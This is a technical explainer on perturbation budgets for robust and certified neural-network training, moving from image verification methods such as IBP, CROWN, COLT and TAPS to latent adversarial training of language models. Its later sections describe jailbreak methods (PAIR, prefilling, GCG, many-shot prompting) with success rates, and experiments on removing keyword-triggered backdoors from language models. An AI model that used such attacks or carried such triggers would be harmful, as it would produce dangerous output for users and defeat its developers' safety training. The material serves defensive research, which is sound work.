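Developers often train at a larger budget than the one they verify. Gowal and colleagues got their best IBP result for MNIST at a budget of 0.1 by training at 0.2, and for a budget of 0.2 they trained at 0.4. They found that networks trained this way generalise better, probably because networks are slightly less robust on new images than on training images, and a larger training budget leaves a margin for the difference. Without a larger training budget, the margin can be small. Mądry and colleagues found that the accuracy of their MNIST network under attack fell sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3.

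Training with a larger budget than the one used for testing usually lowers ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where this loss is already severe, Gowal and colleagues trained and tested at the same budget.

Certified training also raises the budget gradually from zero, so that training can adapt the weights to each small increase before the next. In the two-neuron network, the IBP margin is $3.5 - 4\epsilon$, which equals the ordinary margin at $\epsilon = 0$ and falls by only 0.4 when $\epsilon$ rises by 0.1. While raising the budget, Gowal and colleagues also shifted the loss from the ordinary loss alone to an equal mix of the ordinary and bound losses.

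Training can fail if the budget rises too quickly. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the increase took 150 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10. On MNIST with a target of 0.4, plain IBP training failed to converge when the budget rose 2.5 times faster, but adding a term to the loss fixed this. The standard schedule that Melis and colleagues used in 2026 still keeps the budget at zero for one epoch, then raises it smoothly to the target.

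Adversarial training has a related problem when it uses a one-step attack of fixed size. The budget is meant to be an upper limit, but such an attack tests changes of roughly one size. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained at 8/255 that did well against one-step attacks of size 6/255 and badly against those of size 2/255. To prevent this "epsilon overfitting", the paper proposes varying the step size at random, up to a maximum that depends on how sharply the loss curves. A proof at 8/255 cannot have this gap, because it covers all smaller changes.

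### How attacks help choose the problems for verifiers

Verification competitions need problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and benchmark developers use attacks to find them. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 competition, which has several examples of this.

One benchmark contains two small vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and compare the patches. The budget is 1/255 on CIFAR-10, though the developers trained one of the networks at 2/255. They discarded every test image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. They also discarded the images that a basic version of CROWN could easily prove robust, then picked 100 of the rest at random for each network.

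A verifier's success rate on such a benchmark differs from the network's certified accuracy. Suppose PGD breaks 400 of 1,000 images, CROWN proves 350 robust, and the benchmark keeps the remaining 250. If a better verifier proves 50 of those robust, it solves 20% of the benchmark, but the network's certified accuracy is 40%, because 350 plus 50 of the original 1,000 images are proved robust.

Removing the images that PGD can break also leaves almost no known counterexamples, so the organisers would rarely catch a tool that wrongly returns "robust". The same team therefore left some images with counterexamples in its CIFAR-100 benchmark, where they make up about 18% of the problems.

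In the power-grid benchmark, PGD helped to set the budget. The networks predict how to run a grid to meet a given demand for power. The developers start from a demand with a known workable solution, vary it, and check whether the prediction breaks a physical limit, such as the maximum flow on a line, by more than a set tolerance. They adjusted both the range of demand and the tolerance according to whether PGD could easily find a violation. This produces good test problems, but a proof would then cover a tolerance chosen to suit the benchmark, which may not be the one a grid operator needs.

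The budgets in Collins Aerospace's benchmark look more like engineering requirements. The benchmark's networks use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Each robustness problem lets 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% and keeps the others fixed. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs, so these are large changes to a few readings, whereas an image budget allows tiny changes to every pixel. But Ladner and colleagues don't link the percentages to the accuracy of any particular sensor.

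Benchmark developers can also use failed proofs to select problems. For the benchmark of networks trained to be easy to certify, the developers sorted test images by how long the verifier α,β-CROWN took on each one. The verifier had failed to solve 30% of the chosen problems within 1,000 seconds, compared with 5% across the full test sets. A low score on this benchmark therefore partly reflects how its developers chose the images.

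### Balls that contain other classes

A robustness proof assumes that the original label is right for every image in the ball. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this is often false on MNIST. They looked for "invariance-based adversarial examples", in which the perturbation changes the label people give but not the label the network gives.

Their automated attack takes a digit and searches the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for slight shifts and rotations. It then uses that image to build a perturbation within the budget. They also made some examples by hand. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

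| Max-norm budget | Success of the automated attack | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4 agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, the latter being about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proofs were correct that the network's answer would not change, but the changes to the inputs had altered the right answer.

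This casts doubt on some of the best MNIST results. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on the images where the attack succeeded, so its certified accuracy at 0.3 could be at most about 79%. Gowal and colleagues certified 92%. The automated attack used only 100 images, but the resulting margin of error of about eight points is too small to explain the difference. The network must therefore misclassify perturbed versions of some certified images.

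Checking whether the balls overlap would not have revealed this. Two different images made only of black and white pixels are always exactly 1 apart in the max norm, so balls of radius 0.4 around them never touch. The images that changed people's minds lie between the images in the dataset, where there are no labels.

Tramèr and colleagues define the ideal limit for each image as the smallest perturbation that gives it a different true class:

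$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people assign } x + \delta \text{ to another class}\}.$$

A budget above $\epsilon^*(x)$ forces the network to be wrong somewhere in the ball, while a budget below it may leave the network vulnerable to larger changes that people would ignore. No single budget avoids both problems unless the distance measure matches human judgement, so that every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class.

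They also proved that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task. With a perfect measure, one could classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each image the label of the nearest example.

The problem is probably much smaller with a budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel change by at most about 3% of the brightness range. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same problem will appear on other image tasks once networks for those tasks resist larger changes.

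### Changes that fall outside the ball

Small balls avoid most of these class changes, but they also exclude many changes that happen in practice. For example, if a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the right, some pixels go from black to white. The max-norm distance between the two images is then 1, the largest possible, although people would still read the same digit.

The Euclidean norm has a similar problem. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, a perturbation of norm 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm leaves the bird recognisable.

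A proof also doesn't cover changes even slightly larger than the budget. The two-neuron network is provably robust at 1.74 but has a counterexample at 1.76. Real attackers have no reason to stop at 8/255, and reporting certified accuracy at only one budget doesn't show how quickly it falls at larger ones.

The best argument for norm balls is that robustness within them is a minimum requirement. If moving every pixel by one brightness step changes the label on a clear photograph, the network has a fault, regardless of what other changes the photograph might undergo in use. Mądry and colleagues described robustness to well-defined attacks as a stepping stone to full resistance. The minimum-requirement argument justifies testing with norm balls, but not treating a good result as evidence of safety against rotation, blur or bad weather.

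### A separate budget for each input

Instead of asking whether a network is robust at a fixed budget, a developer can calculate how far the guarantee extends for each input. For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm, Brau and colleagues give the radius as

$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where $m(x)$ is the gap between the two highest scores. They compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A network with $L = 1$ has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, for which a margin of 0.34 is enough. By the norm conversion, 0.24 covers max-norm changes of up to about 1.1/255.

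Reporting a radius lets users compare the guarantee with their own requirements, and a distribution of radii shows how quickly certified accuracy falls as the budget grows. Radii don't solve the problem of changed classes, because they depend on the network's scores, while $\epsilon^*(x)$ depends on people's judgements. If the radius is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the certificate covers inputs that the network gets wrong. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that data augmentation may help with both kinds of error, since it can add examples of changes that alter the class and of changes that don't.

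### Perturbation sets that are not norm balls

Developers can also describe the realistic change directly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. The real change has only one dimension, such as the distance moved, but the benchmark uses the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The proof must cover the box of all images within these ranges. Like IBP, this method ignores how the pixels depend on one another, so the box contains images that no camera movement could produce. The movements are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

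Another benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit. The norm ball limits the generator's settings instead of the pixels, so a small ball can allow large but realistic changes to the image. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include every way real handwriting slants.

Text needs a different approach because a letter can't be changed by a fraction. Brau and colleagues describe certificates whose radius is a whole number of edits to the text. The competition's text benchmark instead represents each sentence as 30 numbers. Its developers paraphrased a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. They used the same boxes for adversarial training and verification. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it.

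Controllers with few inputs can sometimes be verified without a budget. One benchmark covers control tasks with two to six state variables, such as position and speed, and is used to check whether a safety property holds in every state within fixed limits, not just in states close to training samples. The developers still have to choose the limits, but they can base them on where the system will operate.

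## Internal budgets derived from the input budget

Researchers can also directly perturb a network's internal activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. These perturbations need a budget too, but human judgement is little help in setting it because nobody can see whether an activation has changed too much. However, the chosen input budget limits how far each activation can move, and an internal budget calculated from this limit can support a proof about the inputs.

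### The reachable set

Cut a network after layer $k$. Let $g$ stand for the layers before the cut, and let $m_k(a)$ be the margin that the remaining layers compute from activations $a$. The reachable set contains all the activations that permitted inputs can produce at the cut:

$$R_k(x) = \{\,g(x') : x' \in B_\epsilon(x)\,\}.$$

In the two-neuron network, the activations are $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and the margin is $3.5 - h_1 - h_2$. The original input $(0,0)$ produces the activations $(0,0)$. Take an input budget of 1. The values entering the two ReLUs have a sum of $2x_1$ and a difference of $2x_2$, both between $-2$ and 2, so their absolute values add up to at most 2. The ReLUs then turn negative values into zero. The reachable set is therefore the triangle

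$$h_1 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_1 + h_2 \le 2.$$

The margin is lowest along the triangle's long side, where it equals 1.5. This is the true worst margin, because minimising over the reachable set is the same problem as minimising over the inputs.

In deeper networks, the reachable set is generally not convex, and Wong and Kolter note that describing it exactly takes an integer program or a satisfiability solver. Most verifiers enclose it in a simpler set instead.

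### From the input budget to a range for each neuron

The simplest enclosure is the box that IBP computes, with one range per neuron. In the example at $\epsilon = 1$, both activations have a range of 0 to 2. To find a neuron's lower limit in the next layer, IBP combines the neuron's positive weights with the lower limits of these ranges and its negative weights with the upper limits. For the upper limit, it does the reverse. IBP repeats this up to the layer where the cut is, so every range follows from the input budget.

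The first layer's ranges are exact, but later ones may be too wide. A next-layer neuron computing $h_1 + h_2$ would get a range of 0 to 4, although the sum only ranges from 0 to 2 over the triangle.

Tighter relaxations also work forwards through the layers, because they need a range for each ReLU before they can enclose it between lines. Wong and Kolter warn that if these ranges are too loose, an adversary can too freely choose later activations that no actual input produces. But tight ranges take a lot of computation, so verifiers often use a looser relaxation for the internal ranges than for the final margin, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) note in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*.

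### When internal robustness proves input robustness

Suppose $S$ is any set of activations that contains the reachable set, and $\underline{m}_S$ is a sound lower bound on the margin over $S$. Then

$$\min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} m(x') \;=\; \min_{a \in R_k(x)} m_k(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in S} m_k(a) \;\ge\; \underline{m}_S.$$

If $\underline{m}_S$ is positive, the network is robust to every permitted input change. The first inequality needs $S$ to cover the whole reachable set, and the second needs a sound bound. An attack on the activations in $S$ can't provide that bound, even if every attempt fails.

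In the two-neuron network, the part after the cut is linear, so its minimum over a ball is easy to calculate exactly. For a ball of radius $r$ around $(0,0)$, the lowest margin is $3.5 - 2r$ in the max norm and $3.5 - \sqrt{2}\,r$ in the Euclidean norm.

| Internal set at $\epsilon = 1$ | Covers the triangle? | Worst activations | Margin there | Proves robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm ball, radius 2 | Yes | $(2, 2)$ | −0.5 | No |
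| Euclidean ball, radius 2 | Yes | $(1.41, 1.41)$ | 0.67 | Yes |
| Max-norm ball, radius 1 | No | $(1, 1)$ | 1.5 | No |

The larger max-norm ball gives the same result as IBP because its worst point is the corner of the IBP box. The Euclidean ball of the same radius excludes that corner, which is enough for a proof.

The smaller max-norm ball happens to give the correct worst margin, but it misses reachable activations such as $(2,0)$, which the input $(1,1)$ produces. If the last layer computed $3.5 - 2h_1$ instead, the lowest margin in this ball would still be 1.5, but the input $(1,1)$ would have a margin of $-0.5$. Someone who tested only the small ball would wrongly conclude that this second network was robust.

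One internal proof can cover several sets of input changes. In the example, the lowest margin in a max-norm ball of radius 1.7 is 0.1, so the ball is proved safe. If only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ changes, by up to 1.7, both activations stay within that ball. The proof therefore covers both cases, and a verifier only needs to check that the new activations fit inside the ball.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied this shortcut for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Each choice of pixels is a separate verification problem. The internal set has to be large enough to cover many of these problems, but a larger set is harder to prove safe because its wider ranges leave more ReLUs unstable. Das and colleagues found that the shortcut was very unlikely to save time on some networks. Their method for deciding where to use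 it was on average 1.13 times as fast as the previous way of applying it.

### Converting a budget with a Lipschitz constant

The radius of 2 for the Euclidean ball comes from the Lipschitz constant of the first layer. If the layers before the cut have Lipschitz constant $L_k$ in the Euclidean norm, an input change of size $r$ can move the activations by at most $L_k r$. A ball of that radius around the original activations therefore contains the reachable set.

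Brau and colleagues give the rules for finding a valid constant. For a linear layer it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most that the layer can stretch any input change. For a ReLU it is 1, and the constants of successive layers multiply. The conversion for the two-neuron network takes three steps:

1. The input square has a half-width of 1, so its corners are $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. A Euclidean ball of radius $\sqrt{2}$ contains it.
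2. The first layer stretches every direction by exactly $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a radius of $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$.
3. The ReLUs can't increase this distance, so the internal budget is 2.

For an input budget $\epsilon$, the internal budget is $2\epsilon$ and the proven margin is $3.5 - 2\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. The margin is positive up to $\epsilon \approx 1.24$, compared with 0.875 for IBP, 1.17 for CROWN and a true limit of 1.75. The gap between 1.24 and 1.75 comes entirely from step 1. The worst activations in the Euclidean ball, $(1.41, 1.41)$, come from the input $(1.41, 0)$, which lies inside the circle but outside the square.

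That step loses much more on images. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, a max-norm budget of 2/255 becomes a Euclidean budget of 0.43. An attacker can change a single value by about 111 brightness steps under the Euclidean budget, compared with only 2 under the original.

Depth loosens the bound further. If each of six layers has a Lipschitz constant of 3, the product is 729, and an input budget of 0.43 becomes an internal budget of more than 300. The activations usually move far less than this, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Wong and Kolter found that bounds built from layer-by-layer norms were typically many orders of magnitude worse than their own.

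Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this growth by design. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the input budget of 0.43 is also a valid internal budget at every later layer. The network still needs a large enough margin between its two highest scores. With a constant of 1, the certificate formula requires a margin of at least 0.61 to cover a distance of 0.43. A margin of 0.3 would cover only 0.21.

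### COLT: attacks inside the enclosure

Internal budgets of this kind can also guide training. Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, introduced convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), in which a relaxation computes an enclosure of the reachable set and an attack searches inside it for activations that break the proof. It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ordinary PGD attacks on the inputs.
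2. Freeze the first layer and enclose the activations it can produce.
3. Run PGD on the activations inside this enclosure.
4. Train the later layers to classify the attacked activations correctly.
5. Freeze the next layer as well, compute a new enclosure there, and repeat.

The enclosure is a zonotope, a shape that can record how neurons depend on one another. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which adopts the same training procedure, writes it as

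$$\{\,c + A e : e \in [-1,1]^m\,\},$$

where $c$ is the centre and the matrix $A$ sets the shape. This form makes the attack simple. PGD changes the numbers in $e$ and returns any that leave the range from $-1$ to 1, so the activations never leave the enclosure.

For the two-neuron network at $\epsilon = 1$, the zonotope encloses each ReLU between the parallel lines $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$, where $z$ is the ReLU's input. The activations become

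$$h_1 = \tfrac12(e_1 + e_2 + 1 + e_3), \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12(e_1 - e_2 + 1 + e_4).$$

Their sum is at most 3, so the lowest margin is 0.5, the same as with CROWN. An attack can reach this margin at the activations $(1.5, 1.5)$, which lie outside the triangle. In step 4, the developer would adjust the last layer to raise the margin at that point.

According to De Palma and colleagues, each stage's loss has further terms, including a penalty on the next layer's unstable ReLUs based on the product of the distances from zero to their lower and upper bounds. The developer also shifts the loss gradually from the previous stage's attack to the new one. The training budget is slightly larger than the one to be verified.

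The ranges for these zonotopes are estimated from random projections and can be too narrow, so the enclosure used in training may miss some reachable activations. This doesn't affect the final guarantee, because Balunovic and Vechev certified the finished network separately with a mixed-integer solver.

### What COLT achieved and what overtook it

When COLT was published in 2020, it had the best result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a certified accuracy of 60.5% and an ordinary accuracy of 78.4%. The best concurrent method reached 54.0% and 71.5%. But the stages made training slow. A four-layer network took almost two days to train, and Balunovic and Vechev warn on their code page that certifying the 10,000 test images can take several days.

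The table shows how later methods compare on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLT, as published (2020) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 27.5% |
| COLT, rerun (2022) | 78.4% | 61.9% | 28.7% |
| IBP-R (2022) | 78.2% | 62.0% | 27.9% |
| SABR (2022) | 79.2% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| TAPS (2023) | 75.1% | 61.6% | 35.1% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6% | 64.4% | 35.1% |

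IBP-R matched COLT at an input budget of 2/255 without training in stages. De Palma and colleagues trained both methods in the same software, where IBP-R took 2.6 hours and COLT took 8.5. COLT's certified accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.9%, which they attribute to their newer branch-and-bound verifier.

TAPS kept the idea of an internal attack but removed a restriction in COLT. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, point out that COLT trains the later layers to tolerate loose ranges but never trains the early layers to produce tight ones. In the two-neuron network, a developer using COLT can change the output weights in response to an attack at $(1.5, 1.5)$, but can't change the first layer so that the point falls outside the enclosure.

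TAPS lets the developer do both. It uses an IBP box and passes the gradient from the attacked activations back to the limits of the box. Suppose a neuron's range is 0 to 2. If the attack ends at 2, the whole gradient goes to the upper limit, and training can lower that limit by changing earlier weights. If the attack ends at 1.75, three quarters of the gradient goes to the upper limit. If it ends at the midpoint, 1, neither limit receives any gradient.

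Mao and colleagues report that TAPS significantly improved certified accuracy over COLT, but at 2/255 the COLT networks in the 2022 rerun had slightly higher certified accuracy than TAPS and about three points higher ordinary accuracy. TAPS did much better than COLT at 8/255, but its network has about eight times as many parameters as the COLT networks in the rerun. Plain IBP certified 35.0% at 8/255 on the larger architecture, so the internal attack probably explains little of the gain. SABR and the other mixed losses need no stages, and De Palma built CC-Dist on one of these losses.

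### Activations that no permitted input can produce

An enclosure usually contains activations outside the reachable set, so a test over the enclosure is stricter than the input budget requires. In the example, the max-norm ball of radius 2 fails the test at $(2,2)$, but only the input $(2,0)$ produces those activations, and it is outside the input budget of 1. An internal failure therefore counts as a counterexample only once someone finds a permitted input that causes it.

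Unreachable activations fill half of the IBP box in the example, and their share grows quickly with the number of neurons. If ten activations can each lie between 0 and 2 but can never add up to more than 2, the reachable set fills one part in 3.6 million of the box.

Layers wider than the input make the mismatch worse. The CIFAR-10 network that De Palma and colleagues used at 2/255 turns 3,072 colour values into 32,768 activations in its first layer. The reachable set there has at most 3,072 dimensions, so if an adversary can move all 32,768 activations independently, inputs produce almost none of the points it can choose.

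Training against these points can waste capacity, since the later layers have to handle cases that never occur. It also doesn't guarantee that a verifier will succeed. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that strong internal attacks are easy to find when the enclosure is loose, and that lowering the loss on them doesn't necessarily tighten the enclosure.

Mao and colleagues found that this problem can be large on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. A network trained only on attacks inside the IBP box had 94.5% accuracy under input attacks, but a verifier certified just 17.5% of the images it tried. Training on these internal attacks alone had evidently not made the later layers easy to bound. When the researchers combined the loss from these attacks with the ordinary IBP loss, certified accuracy rose to 93.6% and accuracy under attack barely changed, at 94.0%.

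*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that networks that resisted attacks on their inputs were highly susceptible to small perturbations of their hidden activations. Both results can hold because the damaging activations may be unreachable from any allowed input. Fine-tuning against the hidden perturbations still raised accuracy under PGD attacks on the inputs, so training on such perturbations can be useful even if they never occur in practice.

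## Internal budgets set by experiment in language models

Calculating an internal budget requires an input budget, and text has no obvious one. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Counting edits gives a rough distance, but changing "safe" to "unsafe" counts the same as changing "big" to "large". Edit counts also work poorly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak may add hundreds of words around a request without changing the request itself.

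Ordinary PGD also doesn't work on tokens, because it has to change its input in small steps and a token can only be replaced whole. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common attack on text, uses gradients to guess which replacement tokens might help, then runs the model on many of the candidates, which is slow. In a comparison by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024), a method that trained on GCG attacks took about 6,500 times as much computation as ordinary training on refusals.

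Neither problem arises inside the model. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a typical 8-billion-parameter model). Each layer adds its output to this list, and the running total is called the residual stream. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works on them and a norm can measure the change. Some developers perturb only the embeddings. In latent adversarial training, the adversary usually perturbs the residual stream at later layers.

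An early proposal, the blog post *Latent Adversarial Training*, presents the method as a practical form of the pseudo-input idea. If a model misbehaves when shown the factors of RSA-2048, an adversary who can edit activations can expose this without knowing the factors, provided it finds the internal change they would cause. But an adversary with no limits always succeeds, because it can push the last layer towards any word. The post therefore suggests barring edits to the last few layers, allowing edits to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each edit. It expects developers to find the right limits by experimenting on small models.

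### The untargeted form

Let $f$ stand for the layers before the perturbation and $g$ for the layers after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the objective

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This is the min-max objective used for image classifiers, with the perturbation applied at a later layer. Training follows the same steps, except that PGD perturbs the activations recorded at the chosen layer instead of the pixels.

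Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to keep the attack out of regions the model never uses. This range resembles those IBP computes, but it comes from a sample of inputs, so it may exclude activations that other inputs produce.

They first tested the method on a ResNet-50 image classifier with eight backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They trained it further on clean images, perturbing either the pixels or a late layer, and then tried the triggers and 18 kinds of attack that the training hadn't used. They judged each method by the best trade-offs it offered between ordinary accuracy and robustness. On this measure, latent training improved robustness to the new attacks by 68% more than pixel training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors with a small patch as the trigger, but only 1.5% for those triggered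 by natural features of a photograph. Most of the pixel-trained versions were more vulnerable to the new attacks than before this training.

The gains on text were much smaller. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, perturbing the third of 24 layers worked about 1% better than perturbing the embeddings, on both human-written attacks and backdoors.

### The targeted form

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a specific goal. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a good answer $y$ and a bad answer $\tilde{y}$. If the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions, $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde{y}$ gives the instructions. The adversary looks for the perturbation that makes the bad answer most likely:

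$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

The developer then updates the weights to make the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely under that perturbation. The adversary may change activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the two answers have different tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got the best results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own Euclidean budget. They chose the budgets by trying several values. They also trained on harmless conversations to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

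The table shows how often six attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B, as scored by another language model. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Prefilling writes the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for tokens to add to the prompt. Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
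|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The last column combines perturbed embeddings with perturbed later layers, so its results can't be attributed to the deeper perturbations alone. On Llama-2-7B, training against embedding attacks alone had already reduced the success rate of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0% and of GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adversarial training also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

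The backdoor experiments are better evidence for working inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared, and tried to remove this behaviour without using the keyword. They scored the answers with a model trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. With the keyword present, one model's answers scored −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred answers, and 2.7 after the same training with latent attacks. The adversary could bring out the harmful behaviour directly, so nobody had to guess the keyword. But the developers knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, and removal wasn't always complete. Another model scored only 0.0 with its keyword, compared with 3.9 without it.

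They also used latent attacks, with less success, to make models forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. Much of the knowledge was evidently still there, since retraining on two examples, up to 20 times, restored 60% of the lost performance on average. The figure was 75% for forgetting methods without latent attacks.

### Radii in recent papers

Four papers report the Euclidean radius they used. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with latent attacks as a baseline for their own defence. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) replaced harmful requests with 66 statements such as "I insult people" and trained the model to disagree with them under attack. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*,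 Duddu and He (2026) trained models not to reveal personal details from confidential documents. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied language models that classify text, for example as spam.

| Work | Radius | Where the adversary acts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assogba and colleagues | 6.0 | Embedding and layers 8, 16 and 24 | Four models, 2 to 9 billion parameters |
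| Merzouk and colleagues | 6.0 | Embedding and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Three models, 7 to 8 billion |
| Duddu and He | 2.0 | Four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of depth | Three models, 7 to 9 billion |
| He and colleagues, latent attack | 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 | Layer 4 or 8, final 20 tokens only | Three models, 1.4 to 8 billion |
| He and colleagues, embedding attack | 0.05 | Embedding | The same three models |

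The largest radius is 120 times the smallest, but the defence trained with it isn't necessarily 120 times as strong, because activations differ in length between models and between layers. The residual stream usually gets longer as each layer adds to it, so a radius of 1 might be large at the embedding and negligible near the output.

The number of tokens matters too. If a budget of 1.0 is shared evenly across 20 tokens, each token can change by $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. If the budget applies to each token separately, the total change can reach $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. An adversary with a separate budget at each of four layers can also push in the same direction at every one, so a radius of 2.0 per layer may add up to a change of 8, ignoring the effect of the layers in between.

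Distance measures also differ in whether they treat all neurons alike. If one neuron normally varies by 10 and another by 0.01, a change of 1 is routine for the first and enormous for the second. Casper and colleagues therefore tried a distance that adjusts for each neuron's normal activations. They found no clear difference in results, so the adjustment may matter less in practice than the other differences. However, a radius in adjusted units can't be compared with one in ordinary units.

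### Expressing a radius as a share of activation length

A more useful figure is the radius divided by the typical length of the activations it applies to:

$$\rho = \frac{\epsilon}{\text{median}\,\|h\|}.$$

A developer finds the typical activation length by running the model on a sample of ordinary prompts and recording the Euclidean length of the activation $h$ at each token, separately for each perturbed layer. The median is safer than the mean because a few tokens can have far longer activations than the rest. Most current language models also rescale the residual stream before it enters each layer, so doubling both the activation and the perturbation makes little difference to the layer's input. A budget set relative to activation length is therefore more meaningful than an absolute one.

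As an invented example, suppose the median activation length is 2 at the embedding, 12 at layer 8 and 60 at layer 24. A radius of 6 is then 300% of the typical length at the embedding, 50% at layer 8 and 10% at layer 24. At 50%, the adversary can turn the activation by up to 30 degrees. At 100%, it can cancel the activation completely. At 200% or more, it can replace the activation with any other of the same length, so the activation no longer reliably carries any information about the prompt to later layers.

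A stated radius may also be larger than any change the attack makes. The adversary of Assogba and colleagues takes 16 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. An optimiser such as Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate at each step, so an activation of 4,096 numbers would move by about $16 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{4096} \approx 1.0$. If the budget of 6.0 applies to each token separately, the attack would never reach it. By the same calculation, the eight steps that Duddu and He use would move an activation by about 0.5, while their radius is 2.0. With plain gradient steps, the distance would depend on the size of the gradient. Papers should report both how far the perturbations moved and how far they were allowed to move.

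### The sensitivity study

Merzouk and colleagues tested how much the radius and the choice of layer matter. Attack success kept falling as the radius grew, but clearly more slowly beyond 1. They used 6 for their main experiments, and argue that a value so far along the flat part of the curve doesn't need careful tuning. They then used the same value on two other models.

When they let the adversary act at only one layer, layers 8 to 16 gave the largest reductions in attack success. The embedding and the final layers were much less effective. Perturbing the embedding and four layers together reached the same attack success in fewer training steps than perturbing any single layer. They suggest that the middle layers hold the relevant abstract concepts, after the model has processed the wording and before it has determined its output. He and colleagues similarly found that a defence that corrects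 activations at one layer worked badly when they placed it late in the network.

The flat curve is good evidence that the exact radius matters little for attack success in this method. It is weaker evidence about standard latent adversarial training, which uses thousands of harmful requests, or about whether a larger radius does more damage to ordinary abilities. The curve may also be flat because the attack runs out of steps before it reaches the larger radii. Merzouk and colleagues also used 16 steps, and if their step size was similar to that of Assogba and colleagues, a radius above 1 would have changed almost nothing.

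### Tuning against lost abilities and needless refusals

Developers have no input budget from which to calculate the radius, so they choose it by experiment. They train versions of the model with different radii and layers, attack each one, and measure how much ability each has lost. Duddu and He searched a grid of settings for a balance between leaked details, task accuracy and general ability. A study by He and colleagues tested different layers and radii and reported the best combination for each model. Developers also tune the training time. Merzouk and colleagues stopped after 30 steps because their model began to lose ability after that.

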